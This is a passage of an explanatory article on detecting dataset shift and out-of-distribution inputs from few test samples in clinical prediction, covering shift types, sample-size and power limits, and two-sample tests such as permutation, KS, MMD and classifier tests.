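# Detecting dataset shift and out-of-distribution inputs from few test samples in high-stakes prediction

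## What are dataset shift and out-of-distribution inputs, and why are test samples often few?

A predictive model learns a relation between inputs and outcomes from past cases, and people then apply it to new ones. Developers usually estimate its accuracy on past cases they held back from training. That estimate carries over to new cases only if they come from the same population. Often they don't, because hospitals buy new scanners, diseases become rarer or more common, or a model built in one city is used in another. *Dataset shift* is a mismatch between the training population and the population where the model is used. An *out-of-distribution* (OoD) input is a single case unlike those the training population produces. Both are easier to detect when there are many new cases, but in medicine someone often has to decide whether either is present after seeing only ten or fifty.

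Suppose a large hospital has trained a model on 50,000 of its patients, 40% of them over 65. The model uses a patient's age, diagnoses and laboratory values to estimate the risk of a serious complication within six months, and doctors use the estimate to decide whom to follow closely. The hospital then gives the model to a small clinic, which sees 50 patients in its first month. The clinic's doctors need to know whether they can rely on the model's estimates.

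Moves like this have gone badly. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, collected hospital examples, and their supplement includes a model that predicted how patients with rheumatoid arthritis would fare. Its AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, was 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied the data. At a public safety-net hospital it was 0.74. (Coin-flipping gives 0.5.)

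### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution in training and the joint distribution in use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

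P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and P(x | y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome. The main types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), P(x), changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, 60% of the clinic's patients might be over 65, but a 70-year-old with the same diagnoses and laboratory values has the same risk in either place. A merger can cause this kind of shift. Finlayson and colleagues mention an urban hospital whose mix of patients changes after it acquires rural primary care practices.

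Covariate shift can make a model's predictions worse even though the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Amos Storkey argues roughly that such a shift is harmless, because that relation still holds, in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the lung cancer risk of a person with given habits, so a correct model of that risk needs no revision. But Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that a model too simple for the true relation may fit well only where most of its training patients lay. They also trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who smoked. Both a simple and a flexible model predicted less well for older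 people when the training set was younger.

In **label shift**, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same, so the outcome becomes more or less frequent but looks the same when it occurs. Suppose that at both sites a raised blood marker appears in 60% of patients who go on to have the complication and in 20% of those who don't. At the hospital 10% of patients have the complication, and at the clinic 4%. By Bayes' rule, a hospital patient with the raised marker has a risk of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%, while a clinic patient with the same marker has a risk of 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.192), or 11%. The model, trained at the hospital, predicts 25% for both, which is more than double the clinic patient's true risk. Yet the share of patients with a raised marker falls only from 24% to 21.6%, or from 12 to about 11 in a sample of 50.

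Dockès and colleagues note that if the new outcome rate is known, the same rule can easily adjust the model's probabilities without retraining. Real cases are rarely this simple. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement cites chest X-ray models for pneumonia that failed at outside hospitals with different rates of the disease, even after training on pooled data from several sites.

In **concept shift** the link itself changes: the same inputs now go with a different risk. If the clinic treats early and aggressively, laboratory values that foretold trouble at the hospital may foretell much less of it there. The best-known clinical case dates from April 2020, when the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-alerting model made by Epic Systems because of spurious alerts. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the pandemic had brought in different patients and changed the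 relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. (One of them chairs the committee that withdrew the model.)

The blood-marker example shows that label shift also changes P(y | x), so the term "concept shift" is best reserved for changes in the relationship between inputs and outcome that a new outcome frequency does not explain. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(y | x) when the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes cancer, and as a change in P(x | y) when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

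They also set aside cases where both factors change at once, as rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. It was reasonable to call them unsolvable then, but their rarity seems doubtful when a model moves between hospitals. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for a bedside monitoring system, anticipates every type of shift at once when a model trained on Boston patients moves to another site: higher levels of a heart-strain marker, an unknown rate of deterioration, and possibly earlier treatment that weakens the link between the marker and deterioration. In theoretical work, *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) develops an assumption that covers covariate and label shift jointly, after critics found either one alone too narrow for common tasks.

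The type of shift matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that adjusting for label shift can make a model's probabilities much worse when the real cause is covariate shift. A new scanner and a new disease rate can change a model's outputs in similar ways, so the mistake is easy to make.

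The terms are fairly recent, and their use is still inconsistent. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). "Dataset shift" comes from the 2009 book, which grew out of a 2006 workshop. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues counted half a dozen other names for the same idea, including "changing environments" and "fracture points". Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift", and concept shift is also called "concept drift". The same name can also have different meanings. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* uses "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, whether or not their relationship to the outcome also changes. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses it for a single image that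 differs from every training image in some respect, such as the scanner or the view. Most researchers would call that image an OoD input.

### A shifted population and a strange patient

Dataset shift is a difference between two populations, whereas a single patient can be an out-of-distribution (OoD) input. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes an OoD input as one to which the training distribution assigns a probability close to zero.

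A population can shift without any individual patient being unusual. If 60% of the clinic's patients are over 65, each may still closely resemble many of the hospital's 20,000 patients of that age, so someone reading the charts one at a time would not notice the shift. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) make this point about retinal photographs in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. When a screening model is used mainly on one subgroup of its original population, every new image resembles training images from that subgroup, so methods that look for outliers are unsuited to detecting the shift. The shift can still do harm. Their model for diabetic eye disease caught between 50% and 79% of the cases needing referral, depending on the patient's ethnic group. A clinic that mostly served the group with the lowest detection rate would miss far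 more disease than the overall figure suggests.

An out-of-distribution input can also appear without dataset shift. In practice, "close to zero" needs a cut-off, so suppose a detector flags the most unusual one-thousandth of the hospital's population, and the clinic's patients come from exactly the same distribution. The chance that it flags at least one of the first 50 patients is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, and the clinic should expect one such patient every twenty months on average. If that patient has a very rare metabolic disorder, the model has almost no relevant training data, even though the population has not changed.

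The two findings call for different responses. If a single patient is unlike the training data, it is sensible for the model to make no prediction and leave the decision to a doctor. If the patient population has shifted, the model may need to be withdrawn or retrained for everybody. The two kinds of detection coincide only when there is a single test case. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observes that shift detection then reduces to anomaly detection, the older search for outliers, which several papers of the time had begun to call out-of-distribution detection. The paper's own shift detectors compare whole sets of cases, so they cannot determine whether a particular case is out of distribution.

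### Null hypothesis, p-value, false alarm rate and power

Researchers usually check whether a population has shifted with a statistical test that compares a *test sample*, the cases seen where the model is now in use, with a *reference set* of cases known to come from the training distribution. The test starts from the *null hypothesis* that nothing has changed. For a clinical model, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) defines this as the equality of two distributions, meaning that every combination of input features and clinical variables is as probable after deployment as before.

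A test on age alone shows how this works. If the null hypothesis is true, each clinic patient has a 40% chance of being over 65, so the expected number among 50 patients is 20. If the clinic counts 28, the binomial distribution gives a 2.9% probability of a count at least that far from 20 in either direction. This is the *p-value*, which is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the clinic had counted 27, the p-value would have been 5.9%.

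The chance that two populations are the same also depends on how likely a shift was before seeing the data, so a p-value of 2.9% does not mean that this chance is 2.9%. A shift between hospitals is very likely. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care datasets pair by pair. Between 18 and 29 of the 48 measurements that vary over a patient's stay differed clearly in all four summaries used (mean, variance, minimum and maximum).

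The clinic has to choose in advance how small a p-value will count as an alarm. The *false alarm rate* is the probability that the test reports a shift when there is none, and the *significance level*, customarily 5%, is the highest false alarm rate the clinic will accept. With 50 patients, the test raises an alarm if 28 or more are over 65, or if 12 or fewer are. Because the number of patients over 65 must be a whole number, the actual false alarm rate is 2.9%, which is below the 5% limit.

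*Power* is the probability that the test detects a shift when there is one. It depends on the size of the shift. If 60% of the clinic's population is over 65, the rule above raises the alarm 77% of the time. If the true figure is 50%, it does so 24% of the time. The lack of an alarm from a small sample is therefore poor evidence that no shift has occurred. A test on inputs also cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

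### Few inputs, few labels, few reference data

At 50 patients a month, the clinic needs ten months to collect 500. Meanwhile, doctors act on the model's risk figures, so the patients whose records are needed to test the model are also the ones harmed if it is wrong. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently at first, with its output hidden from clinicians. This prevents the harm, but it withholds a model that may well be good, and the clinic still collects records at the same rate.

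A shortage of **inputs** is the simplest kind. It affects any new site and lasts much longer for rare conditions. A disease that affects one patient in 200 will appear at the clinic about once every four months, and reorganising the records won't change that. Tests help if they extract more information from each patient or use what the model already learned from the hospital's 50,000 patients.

**Labels**, the true outcomes, can be scarce even where inputs are abundant. The clinic knows a patient's age on arrival, but it learns about a complication up to six months later, by which time the model has scored some 300 people. If the complication rate is 4%, the first month's 50 patients will have about two complications, too few to judge a model by. In the bedside monitoring design, the new site's rate of deterioration is also unknown beforehand, and the plan is to estimate it from the first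 500 patient-days of data. In imaging, labels may arrive quickly but be expensive, since a specialist has to read each picture. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* says the need for this periodic annotation is why hospitals find it hard to track a model's accuracy directly. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical models, recommends watching substitutes in the meantime, such as the spread of predicted risks and summary statistics of the inputs. Because adding patients does not solve the shortage of labels, hospitals need methods that use no labels or make good use of a few.

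Scarce **reference data** get less attention. The hospital in the example has plenty, but the clinic may never see them. Privacy rules or a vendor's contract can leave the clinic with only the model and a one-page summary of the training population. Public data are a weak substitute. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from many American hospitals, as a rare exception among datasets that mostly come from one institution. A small reference set limits a comparison just as a small test sample does. If the hospital released only 100 records, the estimate that 40% of its patients are over 65 would have a standard error of about five percentage points, and adding new patients at the clinic would not reduce that error.

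## How many samples does it take to detect a shift?

The number of samples needed depends mostly on the size of the shift. At the clinic in the example, 48 patients are enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share over 65, but detecting a rise to 50% takes 191. Those figures are for a test on age alone, and a test on many features usually needs more patients. A better test can reduce the number needed only so far, because small samples from two different populations often look alike.

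### One feature, then twenty

Let p₀ be the share of patients over 65 at the hospital, which is 0.4, and p₁ the true share at the clinic. In a sample of n patients, the observed share varies around the true share p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A two-sided test at 5% significance raises the alarm when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from p₀. For 80% of samples to cross that line, p₁ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for n gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook:

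n ≥ [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

For a rise to 60%, the fraction is (0.960 + 0.412) / 0.2, or 6.86, and its square is 47.1, so the clinic needs 48 patients. For a rise to 50%, the numerator hardly changes but the denominator halves, so the fraction roughly doubles, its square roughly quadruples, and the clinic needs 191 patients. This happens because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many patients.

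The formula treats a count of patients as if it followed a normal curve, which makes its answers slightly too low. The exact test on 50 patients, described earlier, has 77% power rather than 80%. NIST cites a textbook correction that adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) cases, which is five here. With 53 patients, the exact test has about 82% power.

The clinic rarely knows in advance which feature has changed. If it tests 20 independent features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at 0.25%, and 3.02 replaces 1.96 in the formula. Detecting a rise to 60% then takes 90 patients instead of 48. In a month with 50 patients, the test would raise an alarm for age only if at least 31 or at most 9 were over 65, and its power would drop from 77% to 45%.

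| True share over 65 at the clinic | Patients needed, testing age alone | Patients needed, testing 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 90 |
| 50% | 191 | 362 |
| 45% | 761 | 1,444 |

At 50 patients a month, collecting enough patients for the last row would take 15 months for age alone and more than two years for 20 features. All these figures assume that the clinic tests once, and testing again every month creates further chances of a false alarm. The required number of patients grows more slowly as features are added. Going from 20 features to 200 raises it only from 90 to about 122 in the first row.

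A Bonferroni test uses the largest single difference. An alternative is to sum the squared differences across all features. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) compares these options for the related problem of finding when a data series changed. Taking the maximum suits a change in a few features but needs a stricter threshold to account for searching across features. A sum can combine many small differences, but it also adds noise from unchanged features.

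Which method needs fewer patients depends on how many features change. If only age changes, to 60%, the sum over 20 independent features needs about 126 patients and Bonferroni needs 90. If all 20 are yes-or-no features and each rises from a share of 40% at the hospital to 45% at the clinic, the sum needs about 100 patients and Bonferroni about 250, while a test on any single feature would need 761. Real clinical features are correlated, as blood pressure is with age, so adding them up usually helps less than this.

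### A limit on every possible test

Could some cleverer test manage with ten patients? For small shifts it could not, and the proof is short. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Every test, however complicated, comes down to a list of the samples that raise the alarm, and drawing a sample on that list is an event. If nothing has shifted, its probability is at most the significance level α. If there is a shift, its probability can be higher by at most the total variation distance. Therefore

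power ≤ α + TV(P₀ⁿ, P₁ⁿ),

where P₀ⁿ is the distribution of a whole sample of n cases without the shift and P₁ⁿ the distribution with it. (A test that also makes random choices obeys the same limit.) Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives the equivalent statement about errors: the smallest possible sum of the false alarm rate and the rate of missed shifts is exactly 1 − TV.

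The total variation (TV) distance between whole samples is often awkward to calculate, so statisticians usually bound it using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over cases drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of that distribution's probability to the other's. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford list two properties that make it useful. KL divergence adds up over independent cases, which TV distance does not, and Pinsker's inequality turns the total into an upper limit on the TV distance, TV ≤ √(KL/2).

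Suppose a laboratory value is normally distributed at both the hospital and the clinic, with the same spread but an average 0.2 standard deviations higher at the clinic. The KL divergence is half the squared shift, or 0.02 per patient. For ten patients it is 0.2, so the total variation distance is at most √0.1, or about 0.32. At 5% significance, no test on these ten values can have power above 37%.

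Calculating the distance exactly in this example gives 0.25, which lowers the limit on power to 30%. No test with a 5% false alarm rate reaches even that limit, because a test's power can exceed its false alarm rate by the full 0.25 only when the false alarm rate is about 38%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for a given false alarm rate raises the alarm when the sample is sufficiently more probable with the shift than without it. Here that means raising the alarm when the average of the ten values is high enough. At a 5% false alarm rate, this test has a power of about 16%. A two-sided test, for a clinic that doesn't know whether the value has gone up or down, has a power of about 10%.

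So even a one-sided test designed for exactly this shift, with both distributions fully known, misses it about five times in six. Its power rises to 41% with 50 patients and reaches 80% with 155.

Pinsker's inequality is most useful for small samples. At 100 patients, the KL divergence reaches 2 and the inequality only limits the total variation (TV) distance to at most 1, which is true of any two distributions. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin-Madison give a version that always stays below 1, TV ≤ 1 − ½e^(−KL). It limits the power at 100 patients to 98%, which is a loose bound because the best one-sided test has 64% power.

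The limit applies to the data given to the test, and summarizing the data can remove the shift altogether. Song proves that if a fixed summary has the same distribution before and after a change, a test using only that summary has no more power than its significance level. Suppose 40% of patients are over 65 at both the clinic and the hospital, but the average age of those patients is 82 at the clinic and 72 at the hospital. A test based only on whether each patient is over 65 would miss the difference at any sample size. Kernel and classifier tests, which compare many features at once, have the same limits.

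### When more reference data stop helping

The calculations so far treat the hospital's 40% as known exactly, which is nearly true with 50,000 patients. If the hospital had released only 100 records, the clinic would need about 89 patients to detect the rise to 60%, instead of 48. With 1,000 records it would need 50, and more records could reduce that only to 48. If the hospital had released 47 records or fewer, no number of clinic patients would be enough for 80% power.

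Bhattacharya and Valiant (2018), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, prove a general result of this kind for data that fall into k categories, such as diagnosis codes. They measure the distance ε between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all categories, which gives twice the total variation distance. With m reference cases, the number of test cases needed to tell two identical distributions from two that are at least ε apart is of the order of

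max( k / (√m · ε²), √k / ε² ).

This result is for tests that are correct with probability at least 2/3, and it holds when m is at least k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and ε is greater than k^(−1/12). In that range, no test that works for every pair of distributions can reduce the number of samples by more than a constant factor. The first term falls as the reference set grows. Once m exceeds k, the second term is larger, and it does not depend on m.

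Suppose there are 1,000 diagnosis codes and ε = 0.6, which means that 30% of patients would need a different code to turn one distribution into the other. The expression comes to 196 with 200 reference cases, 88 with 1,000, and still 88 with 50,000. The theorem leaves the constant factor open, so these values are useful for comparison but are not actual patient counts. The first 800 extra reference cases more than halve the number of test cases, and the next 49,000 don't change its order of magnitude. A clinic that uses a large hospital's data as its reference is therefore limited by the number of its own cases.

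The square root comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday paradox. When there are far more categories than patients, most codes appear once or not at all, and much of the evidence lies in codes that repeat. Among 50 patients with 1,000 equally common codes, the expected number of pairs who share a code is about 1.2. If half the codes disappeared and the rest became twice as common, it would be about 2.4. Even this very large shift would be hard to detect from one month of patients without knowing in advance which codes to watch.

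Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, remove the restriction on ε and allow any error probability δ. With ε now standing for the total variation distance, the number of test cases is of the order of

( k √(log(1/δ) / min(k, m)) + log(1/δ) ) / ε².

The term min(k, m) reflects the same floor, because reference cases beyond k don't help. The dependence on the error probability δ matters because a Bonferroni correction requires δ to be very small. The simple way to make a test more reliable is to repeat it on fresh cases and take a majority vote. But a test that errs one time in three needs dozens of repeats before the vote errs only one time in 400, and the number of cases grows roughly in proportion to log(1/δ). In the optimal test, the leading term grows only with the square root of log(1/δ).

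Merging categories is an easier remedy. Grouping the 1,000 codes into 20 broad classes lowers √k from 32 to 4.5, which cuts the minimum sample size to a seventh if the shift stays equally large. The shift may shrink, though, because changes within a class cancel out. A clinic with 50 patients probably has to accept this and choose classes so that the changes it worries about would occur between classes rather than within them.

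### What high dimension does to power

Most records contain many numerical measurements, and the number of measurements is the *dimension* of the data. High dimension makes a shift harder to detect when only one or two measurements shift and the rest add noise. It can make detection easier when many measurements shift, because KL divergence adds up over independent measurements just as it does over patients. If 20 independent laboratory values each rise by 0.2 standard deviations, the best test on ten patients has a power of 88%, compared with 16% for one value.

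That test relies on advance knowledge of which way every value moves. Ordinary tests lack this information, and two recent papers work out how much harder this makes detection for one popular family, the nearest-neighbour tests. These tests pool the reference and test samples, link every case to the K cases most similar to it, and count the links that run between the samples. Such links are common if both samples come from the same distribution, but if the distributions are far apart, most links stay within one sample.

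Kanekar (2026), in *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*, asks how small a shift these tests can detect as the total number of cases N grows. In up to six dimensions, the smallest detectable shift is of the order of N^(−1/4). A test that uses the known form of the distributions can reach N^(−1/2). To detect a shift half as large, the nearest-neighbour test therefore needs 16 times as many cases, whereas the other test needs four times as many. Above around seven or eight dimensions, depending on how fast K grows with N, a two-sided version of the nearest-neighbour test improves with every added dimension and approaches N^(−1/2). In 25 dimensions, it detects shifts of about N^(−0.43).

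The traditional one-sided test, which signals a shift only when there are too few links between the samples, can fail badly in high dimension. A change in the spread of the data alters the distances within the new sample as well as those between the samples. Depending on its direction, the change can increase the number of links between the samples, which the one-sided test cannot detect. Kanekar simulated 20,000 cases in 25 dimensions and altered the variances of ten of those dimensions. When the variances fell on balance, the one-sided test had almost no power even for large changes, while the two-sided test worked about as well as when they rose. The two versions performed similarly at detecting hockey stories mixed in with baseball stories in a collection of real news articles. The one-sided test's failure therefore depends on the kind of shift, and because nobody knows the kind beforehand,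 the two-sided test is safer.

*Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing* (Chen, 2026) reports results for smaller samples, with 100 cases in each group and 100 dimensions. The test combines the total number of links within the samples with the difference between the two samples' link counts. A shift in the mean shows up in the total. In high dimension, a change in spread shows up almost entirely in the difference, which the classical test for equal samples does not use.

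In those simulations, increasing the standard deviation of every measurement by 8% triggered an alarm about 97% of the time. With the same number of cases but only one measurement per case, a standard test for a change in spread would detect the increase only about 12% of the time. High dimension helps here because each of the 100 measurements carries some evidence, but it made a shift in the mean harder to detect. When the two means were two standard deviations apart in total, the test had a power of about 65%, and the signal weakened as the dimension rose from 2 to 100. A test given the direction of that shift would detect it practically every time.

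These findings are encouraging for some shifts, such as a noisier set of instruments that affects every measurement. They are a less secure guide for the clinic, because Chen's simulations use independent, normally distributed measurements and equal groups twice the size of the clinic's first month, and Kanekar's theorems describe what happens as N grows without limit. Using more neighbours usually gave more power, and Kanekar suggests raising K to about N/30, which is three for 50 clinic patients and 50 reference patients.

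### Rare anomalies and the rule of three

Some shifts only add a few patients of a kind the hospital never saw. Suppose 2% of the clinic's patients have such a condition and the other 98% are just like the hospital's. The probability that a month of 50 patients includes none with the condition is 0.98^50, or 36%. In those months the clinic's sample is indistinguishable from a hospital sample, so even the best possible detector with a 5% false alarm rate has a power of at most 65%.

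Looking for unusual individuals works better for this kind of shift than comparing averages. If each anomalous patient has a laboratory value five standard deviations above normal, a one-sided test on the average of 50 values detects the problem about 22% of the time at 5% significance. Flagging any value so high that only one hospital patient in a thousand exceeds it detects the problem 64% of the time, close to the maximum, with almost the same false alarm rate over 50 patients.

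Even if the clinic has seen no anomalies, it can estimate an upper limit on how common they are. If their true rate is r, the probability of seeing none in n patients is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the upper 95% confidence limit, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This result is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and credited the formula to Hanley.

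After 50 ordinary patients, anomalies could still make up 6% of the clinic's population. Lowering that limit to 2% takes 150 ordinary patients, or three months. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples above 30. It somewhat overstates the limit for smaller samples, giving 30% for ten patients when the exact figure is 26%. Even after ten ordinary patients, then, a quarter of the clinic's population could be unlike anyone in the training data.

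Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If 30 of the clinic's 50 patients are over 65 and none is anomalous, the limit for that age group is about 10%, not 6%. The review also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more frequent than it is. 3/n is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the most likely rate may be far lower.

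The rule also assumes that the clinic recognises every anomalous patient. If its detector catches only half of them, 50 patients without a flag provide as much evidence as 25 would with a detector that misses none, and the limit doubles to about 12%.

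## Which two-sample tests work on small test sets?

With 50 or fewer new cases, the two-sample tests that work best require little or no training on those cases. They compare one number per patient, such as the deployed model's output, or use features prepared on other data. Tests that first train a classifier on the new cases usually detect little until there are hundreds of them. The limits described in the previous section apply to every test, but a poorly chosen test can waste most of the evidence in a small sample.

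Nearly all of these tests have three steps. The analyst first chooses a *representation*, a shorter description of each case, such as a few laboratory values or a neural network's features. The test then computes a *statistic*, a number that tends to grow as the reference set and the test sample become less alike. Finally, the analyst calibrates the test by finding how large the statistic gets when nothing has shifted.

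### Calibration by permutation

Suppose a laboratory value is 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 in five hospital patients, and 7, 9 and 10 in the first three clinic patients. The averages are 5.2 and 8.7. If nothing has shifted, any three of the eight values were equally likely to be the clinic's, and there are 56 ways to choose three. A *permutation test* computes the difference in averages for all 56. Four choices (7, 9, 10; 8, 9, 10; 3, 4, 5; and 3, 4, 6) give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The p-value is 4/56, or 7.1%, so the test does not flag a shift at the 5% level.

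A permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and its false alarm rate holds at any sample size. But very small samples allow only a few possible p-values. With three patients from each site, there are 20 ways to assign the six patients to the two sites, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%, and the test can never raise an alarm at the 5% level. More reference patients solve this particular problem, since three clinic patients and 100 hospital patients allow 176,851 assignments.

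When there are too many choices to list, software draws B of them at random. *A two-sample test for symmetric positive definite matrix distributions* (2026) gives the usual formula:

p = (1 + number of random choices with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

The 1 added in a permutation test's p-value counts the real labelling, so the p-value can never be zero. With 99 random labellings, the smallest possible p-value is 1%. Testing 20 features at the 5% level with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.25% or less for a feature, which takes at least 399 random labellings.

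The cases must also be interchangeable. Each mammography exam has four images, and shuffling related images separately can produce too many false alarms, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole exams. For the same reason, the clinic should shuffle patients rather than visits.

### One number at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of a single number in two samples. For every value z, it computes the share of each sample at or below z, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the example, four of the five hospital values and none of the clinic's are at or below 6, so the statistic is 0.8. Eight of the 56 choices give a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 14%, twice that of the test on averages. The KS test can also detect changes in spread or shape, but this generality makes it less likely to detect a simple change in the average.

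With a very large reference set, a sample of 50 patients triggers an alarm at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about 0.19, and a sample of ten does so if it exceeds 0.41. A Bonferroni correction for testing 20 features raises these thresholds to about 0.25 and 0.55. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 40% to 60%, the gap at that age is 0.20. With 50 patients, this is just above the threshold for testing age alone but below the threshold for testing 20 features.

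The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) suggest instead comparing 100 random splits of the reference data, where nothing has shifted, and setting the threshold at the p-value that only 5% of comparisons fall below. This also helps with samples of 10 to 100 cases, whose p-values can take only a few values.

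*Black box shift detection* (BBSD) avoids most of the correction by running the KS test on the deployed model's outputs. The clinic's model outputs one risk figure per patient, so one test replaces 20. If a model sorts cases into several classes, it outputs a probability for each, and BBSD runs one KS test per class with a Bonferroni correction. A cruder version uses a chi-squared test to compare how often the model predicts each class.

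Rabanser and colleagues credit the idea to Lipton, Wang and Smola, who presented it in 2018 as a way to detect label shift. The method requires a model whose predictions carry some information about the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model must flag patients who have it at a different rate from those who don't. Under label shift, any change in how common the outcome is then changes how often the model flags patients.

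That change can be very small. In the earlier blood-marker example, detecting the fall in raised markers from 24% to 21.6% with 80% power would take about 2,400 patients, or four years at the clinic. If the marker identified the complication perfectly, about 160 patients would be enough. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prove that, for some label shifts, the p-value of BBSD rises as the model's predictions get worse.

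### Comparing whole records with MMD

A test on one feature at a time can miss a change in how features go together. Blood pressure might rise with age at the hospital but not at the clinic, even though the distributions of age and blood pressure are the same at both. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which can also measure the size of a shift, compares whole records. It uses a *kernel*, a function k that gives the similarity of two cases. With m reference cases x and n new cases y, the unbiased estimate is

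MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (mn)] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. If these averages are 0.6 among hospital patients, 0.7 among clinic patients and 0.5 between the two, the result is 0.6 + 0.7 − 1.0, or 0.3. The sums leave out each case's similarity to itself, so the estimate averages zero when there is no shift and can be negative. A permutation test gives the p-value.

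A common kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones. The width σ matters a lot in small samples, because ten patients may not include any two that count as similar if it is too narrow, and all patients count as similar if it is too wide. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between cases, a standard choice that fails when the shift is on a much finer scale than the overall variation.

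Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LOTTERY*, report such a failure on artificial data consisting of a grid of small clusters. With 100 new cases and 4,000 reference cases, MMD with the median width detected the shift 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. A version called MMD-FUSE, which combines several kernels, detected it 41% of the time. Its statistic is a soft maximum:

(1/λ) · log( average over kernels of exp(λ · MMD²) )

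*Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) points out that a plain maximum over kernels would grow as the analyst added more, even irrelevant ones. The permutation test recomputes the combined statistic for each relabelling, so it accounts for the use of several kernels without setting any cases aside.

### Tests that need training

A *classifier two-sample test* trains a classifier to distinguish reference cases from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on cases it has not seen, the two distributions differ. Rabanser and colleagues' version, known as a domain classifier, trains on half the cases and uses a binomial test to check the classifier's accuracy on the other half.

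Suppose the clinic compares its 50 patients with 50 from the hospital. The classifier trains on 25 patients from each site and is tested on the other 50. It must classify at least 32 of them correctly for a one-sided test at the 5% level to detect a shift. With only ten patients from each site, again split in half, it would have to get at least nine of the ten test patients right. If the sites differ only in the share of patients over 65, which is 40% at the hospital and 60% at the clinic, the best possible rule assigns older patients to the clinic and is right 60% of the time. Even if the classifier learns this rule perfectly from the first half, the test on 50 patients has only 34% power. The direct test on age had 77%, but it checked only the feature that had changed and treated the hospital's share as exactly known.

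*Deep kernels* apply the same idea to MMD. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Two-Sample Testing*, use the form

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) · κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y).

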